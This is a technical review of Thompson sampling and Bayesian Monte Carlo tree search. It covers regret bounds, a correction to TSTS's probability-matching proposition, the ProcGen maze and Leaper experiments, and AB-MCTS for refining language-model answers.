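| 1,000 | 2,663 | 320 | 224 |
| 2,046 | 3,809 | 457 | 457 |
| 10,000 | 8,421 | 1,011 | 2,046 |
| 100,000 | 26,629 | 3,198 | 2,046 |

A prior with an entropy of 0.1 nats is highly concentrated. If one ending has most of the probability and the others share the rest equally, that ending must have about 99.2%. Two independent draws from this prior differ 1.6% of the time. Thompson sampling's choice on the first step therefore differs from the optimal path at most 1.6% of the time, and later learning can only lower this figure on average. Over 2,046 steps, its expected regret is at most about 32, while the theorem's bound is 457.

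Such bounds are often loose for ordinary posterior sampling too. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) applies Russo and Van Roy's bound to an agent that plans whole seasons of online retail. Over 500 seasons, the bound is about 660,000, while the agent's simulated regret was 37 in the baseline case and 109 on average over the prior. The paper concludes that the bound "forecasts little", although it rules out an agent that stops learning too early and keeps losing at a constant rate.

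### Greshler and colleagues' example

To show the value of a good prior, Greshler and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with a search that ignores the prior, such as breadth-first search. Exactly one pair in the tree has a reward of 1, and all others have 0. They counted a regret of 1 for each step until the search finds the reward, and 0 afterwards. On average, the search that ignores the prior then has a regret of

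T · (1 − T / (2|Z|))

which is |Z|/2 after |Z| steps. Their theorem gives |Z|√(h(z*)/2) for Thompson sampling after the same number of steps. With a uniform prior this is far worse, about 3,990 against 1,023 for a tree with 2,046 pairs. Thompson sampling has the lower figure if the entropy is below 0.5 nats.

The comparison overstates the regret of the search that ignores the prior. Under the paper's definition, a step that explores below the correct root action adds no regret, even if it does not find the reward. In a binary tree, a search that ignores the prior spends about half its steps on the correct side, so its regret is closer to |Z|/4. With this lower figure, the theorem shows an advantage for Thompson sampling only if the entropy is below 0.125 nats. To meet that threshold, the prior must put about 99% of its probability on a single pair if the rest is spread evenly over 2,046 others,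 compared with about 96% for the original threshold.

### From search steps to one decision

Greshler and colleagues analyze cumulative regret, but planning depends on the simple regret of the final recommendation, which is the error from choosing a bad root action. The two are related but not equivalent, although the paper states that minimizing the first is equivalent to minimizing the second.

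The theorem does give a bound on simple regret if the planner recommends the root action from a randomly chosen past step, as in an ordinary bandit. For returns between 0 and 1, the expected simple regret is then at most

√(½ · |Z| · h(z*) / T)

For the tree with 1,024 endings and an entropy of 0.1 nats, this bound guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.32 after 1,000 steps. Lowering that limit to 0.05 takes 40,920 steps, 20 times the number needed to reveal every reward. If the endings are equally likely, it takes about 2.8 million steps.

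A random past step is a poor basis for a recommendation because it ignores what the search learned afterwards. A planner that has revealed the whole tree can pick the best action and have no simple regret. For ordinary bandits, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports that simple regret is at least exp(−C · R), where R is the cumulative regret and C is a positive constant. If R grows as √T, this bound allows simple regret to fall as fast as exp(−C√T), much faster than the 1/√T from recommending a random past choice. The theorem does not cover better ways of choosing the final action, including those that Greshler and colleagues used in their experiments.

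### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies only if the problems are drawn from the planner's prior. Otherwise, the probability that the planner assigns to a path is not the probability that the path is best. Low entropy then reflects overconfidence, and the actual loss can be far above the theorem's bound.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) constructs a bandit in which this loss never shrinks. Safe arms succeed half the time. Under the planner's prior, each risky arm has a success rate of 3/4 with probability 1/T², and 1/4 otherwise. Over T steps, Thompson sampling will probably never try a risky arm, so it cannot correct the prior. If good risky arms are common, it loses about 0.25 per step. A tree search could make the same mistake if a neural network assigned almost no probability to a good branch being good.

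Smaller errors in the prior can also add up. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) gives an example in which the reward lost to a wrong prior grows with the size of the error times the square of the number of steps. The loss grows this quickly because a wrong prior affects both the choice at each step and the data used for later choices. More data do not always help when the planner's model excludes the truth altogether. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behaviour of Thompson sampling with two arms and a wrong model, and finds that in some cases the average regret stays above zero forever.

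The theorem also assumes exact sampling, meaning that at every step the planner chooses each available pair with exactly its posterior probability of lying on the optimal path. Greshler and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation in general, and their practical algorithm assumes that values in different parts of the tree are independent.

Theorem 1 also requires bounded returns, whereas the practical algorithm uses Gaussian distributions, which are unbounded. Russo and Van Roy extended their version of Pinsker's inequality to rewards whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, but the theorem does not cover this case.

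Finally, the theorem requires each action to lead to a single known state. Greshler and colleagues point out that an agent can still use their search in a random environment if it replans after every move, but the theorem then no longer bounds its regret. Cömer and colleagues' result for random transitions covers only UCB selection.

### Related bounds from 2025 and 2026

No later paper appears to have improved the bound for Thompson sampling tree search itself, but several have extended its ingredients.

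The entropy h(z*) can be large simply because many paths are almost equally good. For ordinary bandits, Gouverneur and colleagues avoid this by grouping actions whose expected rewards differ by at most ε. Their bound uses the entropy of the best group instead of that of the best action, and adds a term εT for the loss within groups. In the tree with 1,024 equally likely endings, forming 32 groups of 32 similar endings would halve the entropy from 6.93 to 3.47 nats. Nobody has yet shown that the grouping argument works for a growing tree, and the argument alone would not remove the factor |Z|.

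The growth of the tree is a separate problem. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026), which uses language models to design circuit boards, treats each new candidate design as a new arm for Thompson sampling. Its informal regret bound is of order √(K_T · T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K_T is the number of arms after T steps. The paper notes that the bound is trivial if every step adds an arm, because √(T · T) = T. A binary tree search also adds an arm at every step until it reaches the bottom of the tree, since each step replaces one available pair with two.

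Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound that allows random transitions. Their agent draws a model of the environment from the posterior, computes the best policy for that model, and follows it for an episode of H steps. Over K episodes with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the Bayesian regret is of order √(S · A · H³ · K), apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with K. No algorithm can improve on this bound for every prior by more than logarithmic factors. The prior may connect the rewards and transitions in any way, so a result in one state can change the posterior for all the others.

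This bound is useful when the agent keeps returning to a small number of states. In a tree, every state is distinct, and the lowest level of the binary tree of depth 10 has 512 states. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the main term is about √(1,024,000 · K), which is below the trivial limit of 10K only after 10,240 episodes. The term that hardly grows with K is of order S²AH², or about 52 million. The algorithm also has to solve the sampled model completely before each episode, which tree search is meant to avoid.

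Goo and Hong did not use the information ratio in their proof. They explain that bounds on the ratio and on the entropy can each be tight, but for different priors, so their product can be much too large. Theorem 1 has a similar weakness, because it combines the entropy of the actual prior with a worst-case ratio of order |Z|. A prior with low entropy may have a much lower ratio.

*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling chooses a wrong arm at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy. This is a different kind of guarantee, which avoids both quantities. An early version of the language model GPT-5.6 found the proof. The arms must be independent under the prior, and each may change only when it is played, but the results from a single arm can depend on each other in any way.

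These conditions can hold for the choice at the root of a tree. The arms are the root actions, and each play reveals one more reward in the subtree below. Suppose the subtrees are independent and the search inside each one uses only its own results. Then, on average, Thompson sampling at the root chooses wrong actions at most twice as often as any other root rule combined with the same search below. The theorem does not require an arm's results to have a fixed distribution, so it still applies when the averages drift.

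The selection rule in Theorem 1 does not quite meet these conditions. It chooses a path within a subtree according to the probability that this path is the best in the whole tree, and that probability also depends on the other subtrees. The factor of two is also relative only to other rules for the root, so if the search inside the subtrees is poor, even the best of those rules may make many mistakes.

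## Thompson sampling tree search in practice, 2024

The exact sampling that Theorem 1 assumes takes a lot of computation, so Greshler and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs less, Thompson Sampling Tree Search (TSTS), for the case where values in different parts of the tree are independent. They tested it with neural networks in a maze game. Accurate uncertainty estimates greatly improved the search, but they helped more with rules that add a bonus than with Thompson sampling.

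### Forward sampling and max-backup

TSTS stores a distribution over the Q value of every action at every state in the tree. Each pass begins with what Greshler and colleagues call forward sampling. Starting at the root, the program draws one value for each action, follows the action with the highest draw, and repeats this at the next state until it reaches a state outside the tree. It adds that state to the tree, and a neural network supplies a mean and standard deviation for each action there.

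The program then works back up the path. It gives each action the distribution of its reward plus the maximum of the values at the next state. Tesauro and colleagues used this max-backup in Bayes-UCT.

In the earlier example, action A has an estimated value of 15 ± 10 and action B has 20 ± 2. If the program draws 27 for A and 21 for B, it follows A. Say the move gives a reward of −1, and the network estimates the values of the two actions at the new state as 10 ± 3 and 14 ± 3. Their maximum is about 14.4 ± 2.7, so the backup changes A from 15 ± 10 to 13.4 ± 2.7. The chance of following A on the next pass falls from 31% to about 2.5%.

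### Proposition 1 and a missing condition

If the values of the leaves (the actions at the edge of the explored tree) are independent, TSTS picks each leaf with exactly the probability that it lies on the optimal path (Proposition 1).

The first half of the proof is correct. The leaves have the right distributions by assumption. Two actions at the same state lead to subtrees with no leaves in common, so their values are independent, and multiplying their cumulative distribution functions gives the exact distribution of the maximum. Adding a known reward only shifts that distribution. By induction, every distribution up to the root is correct, so TSTS chooses each root action with its true probability of being best.

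The second half fails below the root. The probability that a path is optimal is the probability that its first action is best, times the probability that its second action is on the optimal path given that the first one is, and so on. Greshler and colleagues replaced each conditional probability with the unconditional probability that the action is best at its state. But if the first action is best, some action below it is probably worth a lot, and this changes which one is likely to be best.

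For example, suppose one root action is worth exactly 0. The other leads to a choice between a certain −1 and a gamble worth +2 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise. The second root action can only be best if the gamble is worth +2, so the certain −1 is never on the optimal path:

| Leaf | Probability of being on the optimal path | Probability that TSTS picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 90% | 90% |
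| Certain −1 | 0% | 9% |
| Gamble | 10% | 1% |

TSTS goes to the second state only when its draw for that state is +2, which happens 10% of the time. It then discards that draw and samples the gamble again, and 90% of the new draws are −2.

The proposition becomes true if the program draws each leaf's value once per pass and uses the same draws at every level. Because the leaves are independent, values drawn separately have the same joint distribution as the true values, conditional on the search's observations so far. The probability matching of ordinary Thompson sampling therefore carries over to whole paths.

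Drawing every leaf on every pass would be slow in a large tree, but the program can get the same result by sampling only along the path. Suppose it follows an action because its draw implies that the next state is worth v. For continuous distributions, the probability that child i is the one worth v is proportional to

fᵢ(v) / Fᵢ(v)

where fᵢ is the child's density and Fᵢ its cumulative distribution function. The program picks a child with these probabilities, subtracts the child's reward from v, and repeats the step one level down.

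TSTS can choose very differently from exact sampling below the root. Suppose a state there offers a choice between A (15 ± 10) and B (20 ± 2). TSTS follows A with probability 31%, whatever value led the program to that state. If the program went there because it drew a value of 30 for the state, that value almost certainly came from A, and exact sampling would follow A more than 99.99% of the time. For a draw of 21, exact sampling would follow A only 15% of the time.

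The regret bound in Theorem 1 therefore does not cover TSTS as published, even with independent values. The simpler limit of W · T · √(½ · h(z*)) still holds because it depends only on the choice at the root. Sellke and Valiant's factor of two fits TSTS better than it fits the rule in Theorem 1, because TSTS draws afresh at each state, so the search inside a subtree uses only that subtree's results, as their theorem requires.

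### From the theorem to the program

Besides drawing afresh at each state and using unbounded Gaussian values, the program that Greshler and colleagues tested departs from the theorem in other ways:

- The program computes each maximum on a grid of 50 points, then draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Greshler and colleagues found little difference between these draws and draws from the computed distribution.
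- The standard deviations come from a trained network, which can be wrong about its own errors.
- The program treats all leaf values as independent, although a network is likely to make similar errors on similar positions.

The network's successive predictions also need not be consistent with each other, as Bayesian beliefs would be. A Bayesian planner's expected value for a state before looking at it equals the average of the values it expects to assign afterwards. A network may value a move at 10 ± 5 and then, after the program adds the next state, value each of four moves there at 10 ± 5. If we ignore the reward, the max-backup raises the estimate to about 15.1 ± 3.5, although the search has found no move valued above 10.

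### Bayes-UCB in a tree

Because Thompson sampling is not necessarily the best way to explore, Greshler and colleagues also tried a rule without random draws. Bayes-UCB Tree Search (BTS) keeps the max-backup but follows the action whose value distribution has the highest α-quantile, the value that the action falls below with probability α. At a state with N visits,

α = 1 − (1 − α₀) · e^(−(N − 1)/β)

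where α₀ is the quantile level on the first visit and β controls how quickly it rises. Of 16 combinations, α₀ = 0.5 and β = 3 worked best in the maze.

Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier (2012) introduced Bayes-UCB in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems*. After t steps, the rule uses a posterior quantile at level 1 minus a term of order 1/t. For rewards of 0 or 1, they proved a finite-time regret bound that holds for each fixed problem. With a uniform prior, this bound matches the lower bound of Lai and Robbins, according to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) shows that the quantiles stay close to the scores of a non-Bayesian UCB rule for a wide range of priors and reward distributions.

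For Gaussian values, choosing by quantile is the same as adding a certain number of standard deviations to each mean. The table compares BTS with Bayes-UCB at its best setting in the maze, α = 1 − 0.5/N, and with the Bayes-UCT2 rule of Tesauro and colleagues:

| Visits to the state | BTS | Bayes-UCB | Bayes-UCT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
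| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

BTS explores less than the other two rules at first but far more later, because its multiplier eventually grows like √(2N/β), while theirs grow only like √(ln N). At a newly added state, BTS follows the highest estimate, but at a heavily visited state such as the root, it gives great weight to uncertainty.

This schedule would be a poor choice for an ordinary bandit with noisy rewards. Each standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n with the number of plays n, which exactly offsets the growth of the multiplier, so every arm keeps a fixed share of the plays. If two arms differed by 0.1 and the noise were 0.5, BTS would keep playing the worse arm about 41% of the time. The schedule does less harm in a tree with deterministic rewards, where a fully explored branch has no uncertainty left.

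BTS has no regret guarantee. Greshler and colleagues left proving one to future work and noted that extending the bandit analysis to trees is not trivial. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) bounds the Bayesian regret of a related rule, but for bandits rather than trees.

### The maze experiment

ProcGen is a set of games that generate new levels at random, so researchers can test how well an agent performs on unseen levels. In Maze, the agent controls a mouse looking for cheese. It sees an image of the maze, moves in one of four directions, and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the cheese. The agent can save and restore the game, so it can try moves before committing to one.

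Greshler and colleagues trained six independent value networks on 150 mazes. Training on so few mazes leaves the networks much less accurate on new ones. The researchers tested the planners on 500 other mazes and measured the share each planner solved.

The baseline was N-MCTS, an AlphaZero-style neural tree search. In the main comparison, every planner used the same value network and the same rule for choosing the final action, so any difference came from the search.

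For the test of ideal uncertainty, Greshler and colleagues calculated the true Q values with a shortest-path algorithm. They set the standard deviation of each prediction to the size of the network's actual error:

σ(s, a) = |predicted Q(s, a) − true Q(s, a)|

On the training mazes, all planners did about equally well. On the test mazes, every Bayesian planner that used these ideal standard deviations solved significantly more mazes than N-MCTS. BTS did best, followed by Bayes-UCB and Bayes-UCT2, and then TSTS.

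One example maze shows how the uncertainties helped. The network's predictions at the starting position were:

| Move | Predicted value | True value | Ideal standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −1.278 | −1.0 | 0.278 |
| Right | −2.197 | −2.0 | 0.197 |
| Left | −2.375 | −2.0 | 0.375 |
| Down | −3.03 | −3.0 | 0.03 |

The network ranks Up first, and the small standard deviations show that this ranking is reliable. With these values, BTS would choose another move only if it added more than 11 standard deviations to each move's value. BTS followed Up on every pass and found the cheese within 25 passes. N-MCTS had no measure of how accurate the predictions were and spread its passes across all four moves.

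### Why learned uncertainty did not help

When the planners had to rely on learned uncertainties in the maze, the gain over N-MCTS disappeared. Greshler and colleagues tried two common methods. In the first, the network has an additional output for σ, and training minimizes

½ ln σ² + (μ − Q̂)² / (2σ²)

where μ is the predicted value and Q̂ the training target. For a fixed error, this loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so a network that could memorize all its errors would learn the ideal standard deviations for the training mazes. Errors there are smaller than on new mazes, which may have made σ too small in the tests.

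The second method trains five networks from different random starting weights and uses their average as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Averaging made the value predictions more accurate, which mainly helped N-MCTS. The Bayesian planners again gained nothing from the uncertainty estimates.

Disagreement between networks cannot reveal an error they all share. If five networks predict −2.1, −2.2, −2.2, −2.2 and −2.3 when the true value is −5, their standard deviation is only 0.07, but their average is wrong by 2.8. Networks trained on the same 150 mazes may well share such errors.

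### More than an uncertainty estimate

The ideal standard deviations contain more information than any real estimator could provide. With an ordinary Gaussian uncertainty of ±1, about 8% of errors are below 0.1 in magnitude and about 5% are above 2. In this experiment the error was always exactly one standard deviation, so each true value was either μ + σ or μ − σ, and the planner lacked only the sign of the error.

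In the example maze, each of the four predictions is exactly one standard deviation below the true value. BTS adds about one standard deviation on the fourth or fifth visit to a state. If the network usually underestimates values on new mazes, bonus rules could have an advantage over Thompson sampling, but one example is not enough to tell whether it does.

Greshler and colleagues also multiplied each ideal standard deviation by a random factor. With factors between 0.8 and 1.2, BTS still significantly outperformed N-MCTS. But this test leaves the order of the uncertainties almost unchanged. In the example, Down would have a standard deviation of at most 0.036 and Left at least 0.3. A real estimator can assign the same standard deviation to a good prediction and a bad one, so the test gives little evidence of how well BTS would perform with that kind of error.

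The experiment shows that knowing the size of each error helps a great deal in this maze, but not how much a well-calibrated estimator would help. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) directly measures how much a learned model's errors hurt a search. The search picks teams of characters for a multiplayer game, guided by a learned model of win probability. Giving it the true value of every team improved its result by 1.6 points on average, with almost no gain in some simulated worlds and up to 6 points in others. In tasks where true values would hardly improve the search, better uncertainty estimates are unlikely to help much either.

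### A cautious final choice

The planners in the main comparison all chose the root action leading to the path with the highest expected return, calculated by adding the known rewards along the path to the network's prediction at its end. They did not use the max-backup for this choice because it inflates the values of uncertain states.

This choice can also be too optimistic, since the path with the highest estimate is often one the network overrates. If 100 paths have the same true value and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average about 2.5 too high. Averaging many predictions reduces the effect of such errors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) gives this as a reason MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches with a learned model of the game, can plan well even though the model becomes less accurate further ahead.

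Greshler and colleagues found that BTS, with ideal uncertainties, solved significantly more mazes when it chose the final action by a low quantile of each path's return. Suppose path A has an estimated return of 15 ± 10 and path B has one of 20 ± 2. Their 90th percentiles are 27.8 and 22.6, so a search that ranks paths by the 90th percentile would explore A. Their 10th percentiles are 2.2 and 17.4, so a cautious planner would choose B if the search ended with these estimates unchanged.

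### Leaper

In Leaper, a frog has to cross a road and then a river by jumping onto floating logs. Greshler and colleagues trained the network on 100 levels with at most two road lanes and two river lanes. They tested on 100 other levels, which could have more lanes, and gave the frog 25 steps to finish.

Here BTS significantly outperformed N-MCTS even with learned uncertainty. With ideal uncertainty, it solved more than 85% of the test levels.

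Greshler and colleagues attributed the difference from the maze to the kind of uncertainty involved. In Leaper, the network often cannot tell from the image whether a new log is about to appear. This happens in both training and test levels, so the network can learn how uncertain to be. The planner, however, can resolve this uncertainty by simulating the next few steps, because the saved game is deterministic.

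The Leaper results are encouraging for learned uncertainty, but they do not support Thompson sampling, because the comparison included only BTS and N-MCTS. The two methods also use different backups, so part of the gain may have come from the max-backup. Running BTS with the same standard deviation for every prediction would have shown how much the learned uncertainties contributed.

### DNG-MCTS and Wasserstein MCTS in the maze

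Greshler and colleagues also adapted the two earlier Thompson sampling searches to the maze. DNG-MCTS, using the network's estimates instead of rollouts, did worse than TSTS, and much worse when TSTS had the ideal uncertainties. The comparison with ideal uncertainties is uneven because DNG-MCTS learns its uncertainty from its own search results and could not use them. DNG-MCTS also started every new node with a mean of 0, and it performed worse when it started from the network's prediction instead.

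The comparison with Wasserstein MCTS isolates the effect of the backup, because both programs used the same code and Thompson sampling. The Wasserstein backup was slightly worse than the max-backup for most search budgets with learned uncertainty, and significantly worse for all of them with ideal uncertainty.

Wasserstein MCTS worked best in the maze with p = 1, an ordinary average, although Dam and colleagues had gotten better results with much larger values. The maze network may assign high uncertainty to many bad actions, and a large p would pass that uncertainty up the tree almost undiminished.

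### Why Thompson sampling may have lost

Greshler and colleagues noted that TSTS performed poorly even though Thompson sampling performs well in ordinary bandits. They had reused the same random seed for every decision to make TSTS deterministic, but this does not explain the weak results, because the ranking was similar when they let the seed vary. Nor does tuning explain them. It may have helped BTS, which has two adjustable parameters, but Bayes-UCT2 has none and still beat TSTS.

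In the maze, Thompson sampling did better than the optimistic bonus rule when both used the Wasserstein backup. The result for TSTS therefore depends on the combination of selection rule and backup.

One possible cause is that TSTS samples afresh at each state. When it follows a branch because of a high draw, it does not reuse that draw further down, so it may never reach the uncertain action that made the branch look promising. If that action is three levels down and TSTS has a 31% chance of taking the right step at each level, it reaches the action on only 3% of the passes that enter the branch. BTS uses the same kind of optimistic estimate at every level, so it is more likely to follow a promising path to its end. Testing a version of TSTS that reuses its draws would check this explanation.

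The goal of the search may also matter, because the planner benefits only from its final choice and so can try many actions that turn out to be bad. As visits accumulate, BTS explores increasingly uncertain actions, while Thompson sampling mostly returns to the action that already looks best. Tolpin and Shimony had objected to UCB for a similar reason.

BTS also explores mainly near the root and follows the network's best guess at new states, whereas TSTS draws at random throughout the tree. Random choices deep in the tree can waste a small search budget, especially in a maze, where the agent has to make many correct moves in a row. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

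### Uncertainty that helps during training

Learned uncertainty has been more successful when a program uses it to decide what to explore during training. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added it to AlphaZero and MuZero. Their method, EMCTS, passes a variance up the tree along with each value:

variance at this step = variance of the reward + γ² × variance one step later

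The search then adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each action's average value, on top of the usual exploration bonus. An action's standard deviation is the average of the standard deviations from all passes through it. If every pass has a standard deviation of 4, the average stays at 4, whereas treating 100 passes as independent would reduce it to 0.4. Oren and colleagues chose the average because all the predictions come from the same network, so their errors may not cancel out.

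EMCTS bases its uncertainty estimates mainly on how unfamiliar a state is, for example by counting how often the agent has visited similar states. To estimate the uncertainty of a value, it trains a network to predict an upper bound on the variance. Earlier research had found this estimator inadequate for exploration by posterior sampling (Thompson sampling), but Oren and colleagues argue that the problem does not affect UCB exploration, which uses the uncertainty estimate as a bonus.

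In one test, the agent had to write short programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and got a reward only for a correct program. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. Its known solution has six parts with 16 options each, which makes about 16 million combinations. Over 15 training runs, AlphaZero with EMCTS needed far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero. It learned fastest when it counted how often it had seen a program's inputs and outputs, because this encouraged it to try instructions that changed the result.

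Deep Sea is a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time, either left or right, and only one sequence of moves leads to the reward. Ordinary AlphaZero solved it only once, on the smallest grid, when its initial data happened to include the solution. EMCTS solved much larger grids, and needed far fewer samples than a version that used uncertainty to choose actions but did not pass it through the search.

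The task was easier than the maze experiment in one important respect. When EMCTS overrates an unfamiliar state, the agent visits it, and the new data correct the mistake. Greshler and colleagues tested their networks on new mazes without further training, so errors in the uncertainty estimates were not corrected.

An agent can also update its uncertainty while it acts, without retraining. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It trains several models of the environment, because different models may be accurate in different situations. The planner updates its belief in each model during the episode, so a model that has predicted recent events badly has less influence on the search. A common alternative is to pick a model at random for each prediction.

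Search with language models can also reduce uncertainty by evaluating the same step again. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) describes a search in which a reward model scores partial solutions. The search scores the same reasoning several times with random parts of the reward model switched off, and uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then divides the computing budget between rescoring existing steps and generating new ones.

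## AB-MCTS and language-model answers, 2025

A language model can supply the branches of a search tree as well as the value estimates. It can produce a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so the search algorithm has to choose between requesting another answer and improving an existing one. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS), an algorithm from the company Sakana AI that makes this choice by Thompson sampling.

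Each node below the root is a complete answer with a score between 0 and 1. For a programming problem, the score is the fraction of public test cases that the program passes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that a search over complete answers looks for the best node rather than the best path. It also needs no simulated playouts, because the search can score each answer immediately.

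Every step uses one call to the language model. At the root, the model answers the original question. At any other node, it receives that node's answer, the earlier answers on the same path, and the feedback on all of them, then writes a new version. A search that always expands the root is repeated sampling, and one that always expands the newest answer is sequential refinement.

### The branch that generates an answer

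Standard MCTS needs a fixed number of branches at each node. AB-MCTS instead gives every node an extra branch, GEN, which represents generating one more child. The program draws a score for GEN and one for each existing child, then follows the branch with the highest score. If that branch is GEN, the language model writes a new answer, which becomes a child of the current node. If it is an existing child, the program moves to that child and draws again, until it selects GEN or reaches an answer with no children.

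UCB1 cannot score GEN in the usual way, because each new answer immediately becomes its own branch and GEN itself never has any visits or an average. UCB1 gives untried branches an infinite score, so it would choose GEN at the root on every pass, which is repeated sampling. Leaving GEN out of the comparison would stop the tree from ever getting wider. A Bayesian model can score GEN by predicting the score of a new answer from the prior and the scores of earlier answers.

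The difficulty comes partly from how the program records scores. If the program credited GEN with the first score of every answer it had generated, GEN would have an average and a visit count, and a UCB rule could use them. One version of AB-MCTS keeps these records. Thompson sampling also has the practical advantage of letting several copies of the program search in parallel, because their random draws send them to different nodes. Copies using UCB would all choose the same node until new results arrived.

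### AB-MCTS-M: a mixed model

AB-MCTS-M groups the scores at each node. A group consists of one child and everything below it. The model for a score r in group j is

r = αⱼ + σ_y ε

αⱼ = μ_α + σ_α εⱼ

where ε and εⱼ are independent standard normal variables. The quality of the original answer is αⱼ, and σ_y is the spread of scores among its refinements. The average quality of answers to this question is μ_α, and σ_α measures how much the original answers differ in quality. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model.

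GEN is a new group without data. Its quality α₀ comes from the same distribution as the other groups' qualities, so the scores of existing answers affect the prediction for a new one. If every answer so far has scored about 0.1, the model predicts a low score for the next one.

Inoue and colleagues gave μ_α a Gaussian prior of 0.5 ± 0.2 and gave σ_α and σ_y half-normal priors with scales 0.2 and 0.3. The program has to fit the model again at every node it passes through. It does this by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a posterior with a long series of random samples.

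With the two spreads fixed at σ_α = 0.2 and σ_y = 0.3, we can calculate the result by hand. Suppose the first answer and its refinements have scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and a second answer has scored 0.2. The posterior for μ_α is then 0.51 ± 0.15, and the model makes these predictions:

| Branch | Predicted score | Probability of the highest draw |
|---|---|---|
| Refine the first answer | 0.62 ± 0.33 | 45% |
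| Refine the second answer | 0.42 ± 0.36 | 22% |
| Generate a new answer | 0.51 ± 0.39 | 33% |

The prediction for the first answer is below its average of 0.7 because three scores are too few to outweigh the model's estimate for answers in general. GEN has the widest distribution because it includes the uncertainty about a new answer's quality. The Gaussian shape is an approximation, since about 13% of the draws for the first answer are above 1, the highest possible score.

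### AB-MCTS-A: separate records for new answers and refinements

AB-MCTS-A avoids the slow fitting. It places all existing children of a node under a single branch, CONT, for continuing with an earlier answer. The program first draws scores for GEN and CONT. If CONT's score is higher, it draws again to choose among the children. The score of a new answer counts towards GEN at the node where the model wrote it, and towards CONT at the nodes above.

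This structure favours wide trees, because the search must choose CONT at every level to go deeper. If it chooses CONT half the time, it continues past five successive nodes on only about 3% of passes.

The Gaussian version of AB-MCTS-A uses a normal-inverse-chi-squared prior, which is DNG-MCTS's NormalGamma prior written in terms of the variance instead of the precision. After N scores with average r̄, the standard update is

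κ = κ₀ + N and ν = ν₀ + N

m = (κ₀m₀ + N r̄) / κ

ντ² = ν₀τ₀² + Σ(rₙ − r̄)² + (κ₀N/κ)(r̄ − m₀)²

Here m is the estimated mean score and τ² is the estimated variance of a score. The weights of these estimates, measured in numbers of scores, are κ for the mean and ν for the variance. Inoue and colleagues started with m₀ = 0, κ₀ = 1, ν₀ = 1 and τ₀² = 0.1.

Suppose GEN has produced two answers, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Then κ = ν = 3, and

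m = (0 + 1.2) / 3 = 0.4

ντ² = 0.1 + 0.08 + (2/3) × 0.36 = 0.42

so τ² = 0.14. The estimated mean is 0.4, although the two scores average 0.6, because the prior counts as one earlier answer with a score of 0. Inoue and colleagues describe their priors as neutral, with an average score of 0.5, but this one is centred on 0 and gives half its weight to impossible negative scores. The effect is largest for branches with few results.

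The Beta version starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5) and adds each score r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second. The same two answers give Beta(1.7, 1.3), which has a mean of 0.57. This update normally applies to rewards of 0 or 1, but Inoue and colleagues applied it directly to fractional scores and found that it worked well.

### Drawing a score instead of a mean

Inoue and colleagues define their rule as a draw from the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of the next score. Standard Thompson sampling draws a value for the mean score instead. A draw of the next score still varies as much as individual scores do, no matter how many results accumulate.

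The table extends the last example to 100 answers, half scoring 0.8 and half 0.4. The widths are scale parameters for the Gaussian model and standard deviations for the Beta model:

| Quantity drawn | After 2 answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Next score, Gaussian model | 0.40 ± 0.43 | 0.59 ± 0.21 |
| Mean score, Gaussian model | 0.40 ± 0.22 | 0.59 ± 0.02 |
| Beta model | 0.57 ± 0.25 | 0.60 ± 0.05 |

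The Beta version therefore explores much like ordinary Thompson sampling, even though Inoue and colleagues describe its distribution as a distribution over scores. For the Gaussian version of AB-MCTS-A, they describe a draw of the next score, but their formula gives the posterior of the mean and variance.

AB-MCTS-M draws the next score, so it never stops exploring. If refinements of one answer average 0.7 and those of another average 0.5, both with a spread of 0.3, the second answer will produce the higher draw about 32% of the time, however long the search runs.

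The extra exploration may be useful, because the search needs one excellent answer, not a high average. If refinements of one answer score 0.7 ± 0.05 and those of another score 0.5 ± 0.3, only the second has a realistic chance of producing a score above 0.9 (about 9% per attempt). A search that draws means would eventually stop choosing the second answer, while one that draws scores would choose it about a quarter of the time. But AB-MCTS-M cannot represent this difference in spread, because it uses the same σ_y for every answer.

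All versions also keep old scores at full weight. If an answer scores 0.2 and two successive refinements raise the score to 0.5 and then 0.9, AB-MCTS-M treats the three scores at the parent as random variation around a single quality. Their average is 0.53, although the next refinement would start from the answer that scored 0.9. The same drift affects the averages in UCT. Wei and colleagues list the maximum, rather than the average, as the typical backup for code generation.

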